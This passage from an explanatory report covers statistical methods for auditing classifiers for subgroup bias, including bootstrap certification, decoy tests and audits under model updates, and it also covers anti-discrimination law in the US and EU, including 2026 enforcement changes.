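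The advantage disappears if the auditor tests ten groups on the second half and corrects for all ten, which brings the margin back to about 20 points. The search also has fewer records, so it may return the wrong group. A group with a 1% share has only ten members in the second half, and its margin is 31 points. The second half works as a test only once, because an auditor who sees a disappointing result, changes "under 25" to "under 27" and tests again is searching the test data.

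*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes a way to use every record both to find a subgroup and to test it. The method was developed for clinical trials that look for the patients a drug helps most. It repeatedly adds random noise to the estimated effects in all candidate subgroups at once, preserving the overlap between subgroups, and repeats the selection each time. From these repeated selections, it calculates a corrected effect for the subgroup originally selected and a confidence interval that accounts for the selection. The auditor has to be able to write the selection down as a fixed rule, so they can't choose a group because it looks interesting.

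### Flagging a group and certifying that none is badly treated

Showing that one group's gap is real doesn't establish how the classifier treats the others. Cherian and Candès therefore use separate procedures to flag and certify groups. Flagging a group requires evidence that its gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 points, and certifying it requires evidence that the gap is below that tolerance. A group with a measured gap of 4 points and a margin of error of 10 points is neither flagged nor certified.

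Their certificates can be based on bounds that hold for every group at once. They calculate these bounds with the bootstrap, which resamples the existing file to imitate collecting a new one. A slightly simplified version of the method they recommend for gaps in refusal rates works as follows.

1. Calculate each group's gap, which is its refusal rate minus the overall refusal rate.
2. Draw as many records as the file contains, at random and with replacement, so that some records appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate every gap.
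3. For each group, take the amount by which the new gap is lower than the original one and multiply it by the square root of the group's share. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several hundred times. Let *t* be the value that 95% of the recorded results don't exceed.
5. Give each group an upper bound of its original gap plus *t*/√share.

The resampled gaps vary around the original gap roughly as the original gap varies around the true one. Because the third step records the largest movement over all groups, the probability that all the bounds hold at once approaches 95% as the file grows. The auditor can therefore search the whole family, pick the worst group after seeing the data and still rely on its bound. This works even for infinite families if their VC dimension is finite.

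The square-root weight in the third step keeps small groups from supplying nearly all the largest movements. With this weight, if a group with a 5% share has a margin of 20 points, a group with a 20% share has a margin of 10 and a group with a 1% share has a margin of 45. The weight falls faster below a cut-off, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their examples, and a group with a 0.5% share gets a margin of 179 points, too wide to give any information.

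To certify that the classifier treats no group badly, the auditor needs the upper bound on every group's gap to be below the tolerance. If a group's margin of error is 20 points, the auditor can't certify the classifier for that group at a tolerance of 5 points, even if the measured gap is zero. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 16 times as many records, or 32,000 instead of 2,000.

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to estimate each gap's standard error, calculate a *p*-value for the hypothesis that the gap is within the tolerance, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg. They accept a weaker guarantee for flags than for certificates because they think a false flag does less harm. That is reasonable when a flag only starts an investigation, but a regulator about to fine a company over one group might want the stricter standard for flags as well.

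They applied both procedures to 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, with groups formed from race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and accepted that up to 10% of the flags might be false. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, including young black defendants. With the same procedure, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as groups in which a high-risk label was right less often than average. They also certified, with 90% confidence, that black defendants labelled high-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label.

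The guarantees apply to files with many records. In one simulation where the chance of a false certificate should have been 10%, it was 17% with 400 records and 9.5% with 1,600. In another, increasing the number of records from 100 to 1,600 raised the share of qualifying groups that the procedure certified from 15% to 71%.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) builds on this framework but uses a much weaker rule for certificates. A classifier passes if the confidence intervals for the gaps contain zero. Under that rule, a group of 100 with a measured gap of 9 points could pass, and so could almost any group of ten. An auditor who reads "certified" in a report therefore has to check which rule the report used.

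For groups of that size, the usual formulas for a margin of error can also fail. If a classifier refuses all six members of a group, the standard error formula gives zero, as though the acceptance rate were known exactly. For small intersectional groups, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a statistical prior. If the prior treats every acceptance rate as equally likely, six refusals out of six give a 95% interval from 0.4% to 41%. The data therefore support little more than the conclusion that the classifier probably accepts fewer than half of such people.

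### Decoys

Repantis and colleagues estimate how many findings are due to chance by adding properties that are meaningless by construction. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions, then compares error rates for real properties and decoys. For any threshold on the difference in error rates,

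estimated false fraction = (*L* / *K*) × decoys above the threshold / real properties above the threshold

where *L* is the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass. At the decoys' rate, chance alone would pass 0.6 of the 10 real properties, so the estimated false fraction is 0.6/6 = 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this figure within 10%. It then checks each surviving property on separate questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

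The first test used 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. The researchers made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, but five of them involved the three lookups, so those five amounted to one finding. It confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks. SliceLine, which ranks groups without testing them, returned groups with error rates of 85% to 93% on one of these benchmarks, where the model's overall error rate was 51%.

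Decoys had no advantage over standard methods. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same 10% limit selected the same six properties as the decoys and, like them, selected none on the benchmarks. To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern found in them was false.

| Audit | Questions | Properties | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS detects a 15-point difference |
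|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

JANUS used only 100 decoys on LongBench v2, and raising the number to 1,000 cut its rate of false reports there from about 8% to 4%. The last column comes from simulations with one real pattern. JANUS needed a difference of about 37 points in the first two settings and 47 in the third to find that pattern 80% of the time. Its failure to report a pattern on the two benchmarks is therefore almost no evidence that the model's errors lack one. An auditor of a classifier that makes decisions about people could use the same procedure with rules such as "under 25 and rural", but would need far more than 160 records.

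### When each part of an audit stops working

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a whole audit procedure for medical risk scores by giving it problems with known answers. They simulated three cohorts of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, with 15 attributes such as race, income and insurance. For each attribute, they measured the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

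They compared each gap with the smallest one that a test could reliably detect. Let *n* be the number of people with the disease in the attribute's smallest group. For a test at the 5% level that detects a real gap 80% of the time,

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

where 0.3 is an assumed rate. The smallest racial group had about nine people with the disease, which gives 0.60.

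| Attribute | Average gap | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.51 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.10 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

Race had a larger gap than food security, but the gap was significant for fewer diseases. Across all 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of significant results was 0.56. When Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable gap, the correlation rose to 0.78. The test might have missed an age gap three times as large, so the result for age doesn't show that the model treats age groups equally. The formula for the minimum detectable gap is only a rough guide, because the disability gap was below its minimum and still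 significant for every disease.

The largest gap, 0.70, was between groups defined by race and insurance together. The smallest of these groups contained about three people with the disease, which made the minimum detectable gap 1.02. No gap can exceed 1, so Roy and colleagues could not have tested the 0.70 gap reliably, and they reported it without a test.

Another part of the procedure tries to explain a gap by replacing the values of suspected proxies with those of a reference group and measuring how much the predictions change. When the researchers gave it the right columns and only one cause was present, it identified the cause in all 144 cases. Given unrelated columns, it missed the model's reliance on a proxy in all 48 cases. In 36 of these it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it attributed the gap to errors in the patients' recorded outcomes. The output did not show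 whether the model was fair or the search had used the wrong columns, so a report has to list the columns examined.

The researchers also tested two corrections that leave the model unchanged. Recalibrating the scores within each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced that gap in all 48 runs. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept better calibration as proof that a company has fixed a gap in error rates. All these results come from simulated patients, so they are evidence about the audit procedure, not about the size of any disparity in real medicine.

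### More precision from unlabelled records

Calculating error rates requires true outcomes, which often take a lot of work to collect. In medicine, somebody may have to read each patient's file. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) combine a small labelled sample with a large number of unlabelled records. They use the labelled patients to model, separately for each group, the probability of disease given the classifier's score and other recorded facts, then average these probabilities over the unlabelled patients.

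Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of a group's 10,000 unlabelled patients. Among 100 labelled patients from the group, 70% of those flagged and 10% of those not flagged have the disease. If the same rates hold for the unlabelled patients, there are 1,400 cases among the flagged and 800 among the rest, so the classifier detects 1,400/2,200 = 64% of cases. An estimate from the labelled patients alone would rest on about 22 cases and have a standard error of 10 points. Adding the unlabelled patients reduces the standard error to about 8.5 points because they establish the proportion of the group that the classifier flags. The remaining uncertainty is in the 70% and 10% rates, so more unlabelled patients can't reduce it, but using other facts that help predict the disease can.

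In an audit of a model that identifies depression from hospital records, Gao and Gronsbell had 416 labelled patients and 26,925 unlabelled ones. Their method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by 12% to 64%, depending on the measure. With labels alone, the model's accuracy was 8.5 points higher for non-white patients than for white ones, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 17.6. With the unlabelled records added, the difference was 9.0 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 17.4.

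The second interval barely excludes zero, and the audit made 28 comparisons, across seven measures and four attributes, of which one or two would exclude zero by chance. The method also assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of all patients, and so far it compares only two groups named in advance. It can make the test of a candidate subgroup found elsewhere more precise, provided the labelled sample contains enough members of that subgroup.

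### Choosing which queries to send

An auditor with query access can save effort by choosing informative queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems that score text, where the auditor already knows the groups and the true labels and pays for each query. It compares two groups by the difference in their ROC AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people or texts.

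Their method, BAFA, first queries a small sample. It then trains two substitute models that reproduce the classifier's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. BAFA next queries the texts on which the substitutes disagree most, retrains the substitutes, and repeats these steps until the two gaps are close. The table compares BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws queries at random within groups.

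| System | Target error | Queries, BAFA | Queries, stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detector of toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judging professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judging professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is for a detector that the researchers deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The figure for stratified sampling is very uncertain, with an interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter target. At the looser target, the saving was small and of little use, because the true gap was at most 0.045 and an error of 0.05 could hide it. The bounds also depend on the substitutes being flexible enough to imitate the real system.

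In Ajarra and Basu's method, the auditor picks one person from each protected group out of a pool of real records, and the owner returns only the differences between the classifier's decisions. For a man and a woman, the answer is 1 if the classifier accepts only the man, −1 if it accepts only the woman and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer equals the gap in acceptance rates however the auditor pairs people up, and the owner reveals less about the model. In case the owner falsifies some answers, the auditor queries many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS where the owner could corrupt answers with a probability of 40%, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

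Neither method searches for unknown groups. They make it cheaper to measure a gap once the auditor has decided whom to compare.

### When the owner changes the model

A test result applies only to the classifier that made the decisions. If a bank replaces its classifier the next month, a gap may disappear, widen or move to other people. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which changes to a model leave an audited gap unchanged. One earlier approach accepts an update if the new model gives the same answers on a set of audit cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this set has to be so large that the owner could barely change the model.

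In their alternative, the owner declares a class of models that the new model will come from, such as random forests. The auditor uses labelled records to find the models in that class whose gap between two protected groups matches the old model's, within a tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. A weak audit has to find one of them, and a strong audit all of them.

The number of records an audit needs depends on how many different gaps the declared models can produce. For example, a classifier can accept or refuse two women and one man in eight ways, but these give only five different gaps between the women's acceptance rate and the man's. Ajarra and Basu use this kind of count to define the SP dimension, which is never larger than the VC dimension. They prove that a weak audit needs a number of records at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by the square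 of the tolerance. Neither kind of audit is possible if the declared class has infinite VC dimension. An auditor therefore cannot certify anything in advance when the owner reserves the right to switch to any model.

The experiments replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled records, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on data about students. To make the strong audit feasible, the experiments checked a finite sample of models from each class.

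The theory covers gaps between groups the auditor has named, and an update can leave those gaps unchanged while harming a smaller group. For example, an owner could replace a lottery that accepts half of all applicants with a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, and the change would pass an audit that compares men with women.

Owners may also change a model without announcing it, or the people it scores may change. Roy and colleagues tested a monitor for such changes. It adds up how far the gap exceeds its normal level in successive batches of 1,200 patients and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. At a middle setting, it detected 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations after an average of 3,000 patients and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed deteriorations came from another,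 so a threshold that suits one population may fail in another.

Rechecking a known group after an update is easier than finding the group in the first place. The auditor already has the rule that defines the group, so one test on new decisions is enough, and for 100 members the margin is again 10 points instead of 20. Checking whether the update has harmed anyone else takes a new search, with the corrections a search requires.

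## When a measured gap amounts to discrimination

An audit can show that a classifier refuses a group more often than other people and that chance doesn't explain the gap. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on whether the group has a legally protected characteristic, whom a court would compare the group's members with, and whether the organisation can justify the difference.

### The General Motors case

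In the 1970s, five black women sued General Motors and the car workers' union, claiming that the company's "last hired-first fired" layoffs perpetuated earlier discrimination. In the appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, Judge Bright writes that the plant had employed only one black woman before 1970, as a janitor. The company admitted that it had kept women off the assembly line, except in certain areas, until May 1970. Black women therefore had little seniority when the layoffs came, and they lost their jobs under a rule that mentioned neither race nor sex.

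The trial court considered sex and race separately. The judge found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed white women for years, and advised the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim by joining another case. According to Hsu and colleagues, the judge wouldn't let them sue specifically as black women, for fear of multiplying the protected classes. In 1977 the appeal court upheld part of this decision for different reasons and sent the rest back to the trial court. Its ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that black women can't sue as a group.

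Later American courts have mostly accepted combined claims, within limits. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), an appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against black women without discriminating against black men or white women. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a trial court limited such claims to one protected characteristic plus one other, which would exclude many of the groups that a search returns. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), another appeals court let women over 40 bring a combined claim of sex and age discrimination.

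The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). A retired lecturer wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the scheme required couples to have married or registered a partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland had no civil partnerships until 2011, when he was over 60. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that the two together couldn't amount to discrimination if neither did alone. By that reasoning, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women doesn't discriminate. A 2023 EU directive recognises combined grounds, but only for pay.

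### Indirect discrimination and disparate impact

A classifier discriminates directly if it uses a protected attribute to make decisions. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and Sharma notes that the term generally covers decisions based on proxies too.

Under EU law, a neutral rule can discriminate indirectly if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension scheme that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

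The nearest American equivalent is disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that this didn't excuse the employer. Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, a disparate impact case now has three steps.

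1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An audit mainly helps with the first step. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers showed that nonwhite people held most of a salmon cannery's manual jobs and white people held most of its other jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that the workers also had to identify which hiring practice caused the imbalance. An audit of a classifier's decisions avoids much of this difficulty, because the classifier is the practice. If nobody can separate the effects of its inputs, Title VII lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice.

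The third step requires someone to build or find the alternative model. Sharma reports an argument that lenders needn't adopt a fairer model if it predicts repayment less well, because such a model doesn't meet their business objective.

### Federal enforcement in 2026

The US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race because they allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent. It cited New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was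 itself discrimination.

Under the lawyers' reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. Disparate impact then matters only as evidence of probable intent. This reading would make most findings from a search for unknown subgroups useless in court, because an employer is unlikely to have targeted a group that nobody had thought of.

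The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected much of disparate-impact liability. But the opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction:

- **Employment.** The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.
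- **Lending.** In an April 2026 amendment to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" and declared that the federal credit law recognises no disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Fair housing groups and two analytics firms had sued in May to challenge it, Consumer Finance Monitor reported.
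- **Education.** The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- **Housing.** The housing department, HUD, proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact regulations.

### A group with no protected characteristic

Searches often find groups that no discrimination law mentions. In the Dutch student grant audit, one such cluster was vocational students living near their parents. The rule classed 50% of that cluster as high risk, compared with about 14% of other students.

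One response is to treat the cluster as a proxy for a protected group. Based on the cluster sizes and official statistics, about 35% of students with a non-European migration background were in it, compared with only 12% of other students. A rule that singles out this cluster therefore affects a larger share of the first group. The argument holds even though 59% of the cluster had a Dutch or European background, because indirect discrimination concerns the relative effect on the protected group. Those other students may also be protected. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma could complain about an electricity company's placing meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district.

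Sharma's test for proxies would give a different result. It measures how strongly some range of a feature's values indicates membership in a protected group:

strength of evidence = odds of membership in that range / odds of membership overall

Sharma designed the test for single features, but the same calculation works for a cluster. Students with a non-European background make up 41% of this cluster and about 19% of all students, so the strength is (0.41/0.59) / (0.19/0.81), or about 3. Sharma leaves the threshold to the user. One illustration uses 19, which the cluster would reach only if it were about 82% non-European. The test is meant to detect disparate treatment, where the concern is that a model can infer group membership. A feature can put a group at a disadvantage even if it is far too weak to reveal who belongs to that group.

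The proxy argument also covers only part of the problem. The estimated gap between students of different origins was about 10 percentage points, compared with 36 points between the cluster and other students. An agency could remove the gap by origin and still single out vocational students with Dutch parents.

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) argues that algorithms create groups whose members can't understand or control the criteria applied to them, and that the law should protect such groups even if they don't match a traditional ground. This argument applies to the students, who knew what kind of school they attended but not that it multiplied their risk score. European law offers some support for this view. Holstege and colleagues point out that Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees equality before the law without listing any grounds.

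The limits of such protection are hard to set, because every selection rule disadvantages the people it doesn't select. A more workable version would require an agency to give a good reason for each criterion, whoever it affects.

A defender of the rule could argue that the cluster is only a risk category, like drivers with previous accidents. Students who live near their parents can more easily claim to have moved out when they haven't, so checking them more often may be sensible. Testing this argument requires knowing how often students in each category misuse the grant. DUO, the grants agency, had mostly investigated students with high scores, so it couldn't determine the rate among the others from its records. The argument is also weaker for type of education, which has no obvious connection with a false address.

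A rule can be indirectly discriminatory even if it uses a category that predicts misuse well. The category's accuracy helps justify the rule, but the agency must still show that the rule is necessary. In the Dutch case, the proxy argument is the strongest of the three because official statistics established the disadvantage by origin and the agency lacked the evidence to justify that disadvantage. Without those statistics, an auditor could only have asked the agency to defend its criteria.

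### Choosing the comparison group

The right comparison group depends on the claim. In an earlier example, a classifier accepts 70% of white men, 50% of black men, 50% of white women and 30% of black women. The rate for black women is 20 points below the rate for white women (holding sex constant) and for black men (holding race constant), and 40 points below the rate for white men. It is also 20 points below the overall rate if the four groups are equally large, but the overall rate includes black women themselves and two other disadvantaged groups.

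A claim about race alone would compare black with white applicants, and a claim about sex alone would compare women with men. A claim about black women needs a comparison with applicants who are not black women, and the auditor should report which of those applicants the comparison includes. Choosing the comparison with the largest gap is a form of searching, as is looking through many subgroups for a gap, and it requires the same statistical corrections.

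### What to control for

An auditor can also compare only people who are alike in some respect, such as qualifications. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) distinguishes statistical parity, where decisions are unrelated to the protected attribute, from conditional statistical parity, where they are unrelated among people with the same values of chosen features. The paper quotes a US appeals court that framed the comparison as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same".

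Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a job driving lorries, which legally requires a special licence.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| With the licence | 480 of 800 | 240 of 400 |
| Without the licence | 0 of 200 | 0 of 600 |
| All applicants | 480 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 |

The tool accepts 48% of men and 24% of women. It accepts 60% of the men and 60% of the women who have the licence, and nobody without it. Controlling for the licence removes the 24-point gap, and this control is appropriate because the employer couldn't lawfully let unlicensed applicants drive. The gap arises because a larger share of the men hold the licence, and it is not evidence that the tool treats qualified women worse.

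Now suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants. Of these, 800 white applicants and 400 black applicants live in the northern district, and the rest live in the south. The lender accepts 60% of northern applicants of each race and nobody from the south. As before, it accepts 48% of white applicants and 24% of black applicants overall, and controlling for district removes the gap.

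But suppose that 80% of applicants would repay, whatever their race or district. District does not predict repayment in this case, and controlling for it hides a real disadvantage. Among the 800 applicants of each race who would repay, the lender accepts 384 white applicants and 192 black applicants, again 48% and 24%.

Since the two sets of decisions are identical, the auditor cannot use a statistical test on them to determine which control is legitimate. That depends on whether the factor matters for the purpose of the decision, which largely amounts to whether the organisation can justify using it. Many factors are relevant to the decision but also differ between groups. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, as Sharma notes, but the lending industry accepts them as inputs because they also predict repayment.

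Controlling for every input doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same inputs and doesn't use race, people with identical inputs receive the same decision whatever their race, so the auditor will always find a gap of zero. The Dutch rule would pass such an audit, because two students with the same education, age, distance and adjustments received the same score. Conditional Bias Scan compares members of a protected class with similar people outside it, so its results also depend on which attributes the auditor controls for.

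A decision can treat similar people equally and still be unfair. Zhang, Ying and Miao point out that a coin toss satisfies conditional parity. They propose instead to estimate how often decisions differ from the ones people deserved. Nobody observes the deserved decisions, so the method assumes that the decision-maker never gives members of the disadvantaged group a favourable decision they don't deserve, and never denies members of the advantaged group one they do. It also needs a feature that helps predict what people deserve but does not affect how unfairly the decision-maker treats them. The auditor still has to choose which features may count in judging what people deserve.

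An auditor can report the gap without controls and then with each proposed control, giving the reason for each control. A court can then accept or reject each reason without repeating the audit.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. According to Holstege and colleagues, age and gender are generally outside these restrictions, so an audit by age and gender is much easier to do lawfully than one by ethnicity.

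The 2024 version of the AI Act added an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data when "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Providers also had to restrict access to the data, document why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. They couldn't give other parties access to the data, which would exclude an outside auditor if read literally.

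In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. An auditor should therefore check the Act as amended in 2026 before collecting sensitive data, to see which organisations the exception covers and how strict its test of necessity is. The Dutch audit avoided the problem by using official totals for origin.

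### New York City's rules on combined groups

The 1978 American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Federal agencies told employers in questions and answers published the next year that they didn't need to compare combinations such as black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a procedure with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. This reasoning doesn't hold for a tool that accepts only black men and white women, which can have a ratio of 100% for both race and sex.

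New York City's Local Law 144 does require auditors to check combinations of race and sex. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the earlier example, the ratio for black women is 30/70, or 0.43. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the fraction of each group that scores above the median. The employer has to publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

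The racial and ethnic categories come from the EEO-1, a federal report that large employers file on their workforce. Combining the seven categories with two sexes gives 14 groups. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the report, which would leave the city's law referring to a form that no longer exists. The required comparisons don't include age or disability, so an audit can comply with the law without revealing that a tool rejects most women over 60.

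An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. A group's share of the data is a poor measure of how reliable its rate is. A group of 900 in a file of 50,000 candidates falls below the limit, although the standard error of its selection rate is at most 1.7 percentage points, while a group of five in a file of 200 is above the limit with a standard error that can be as large as 22 points.
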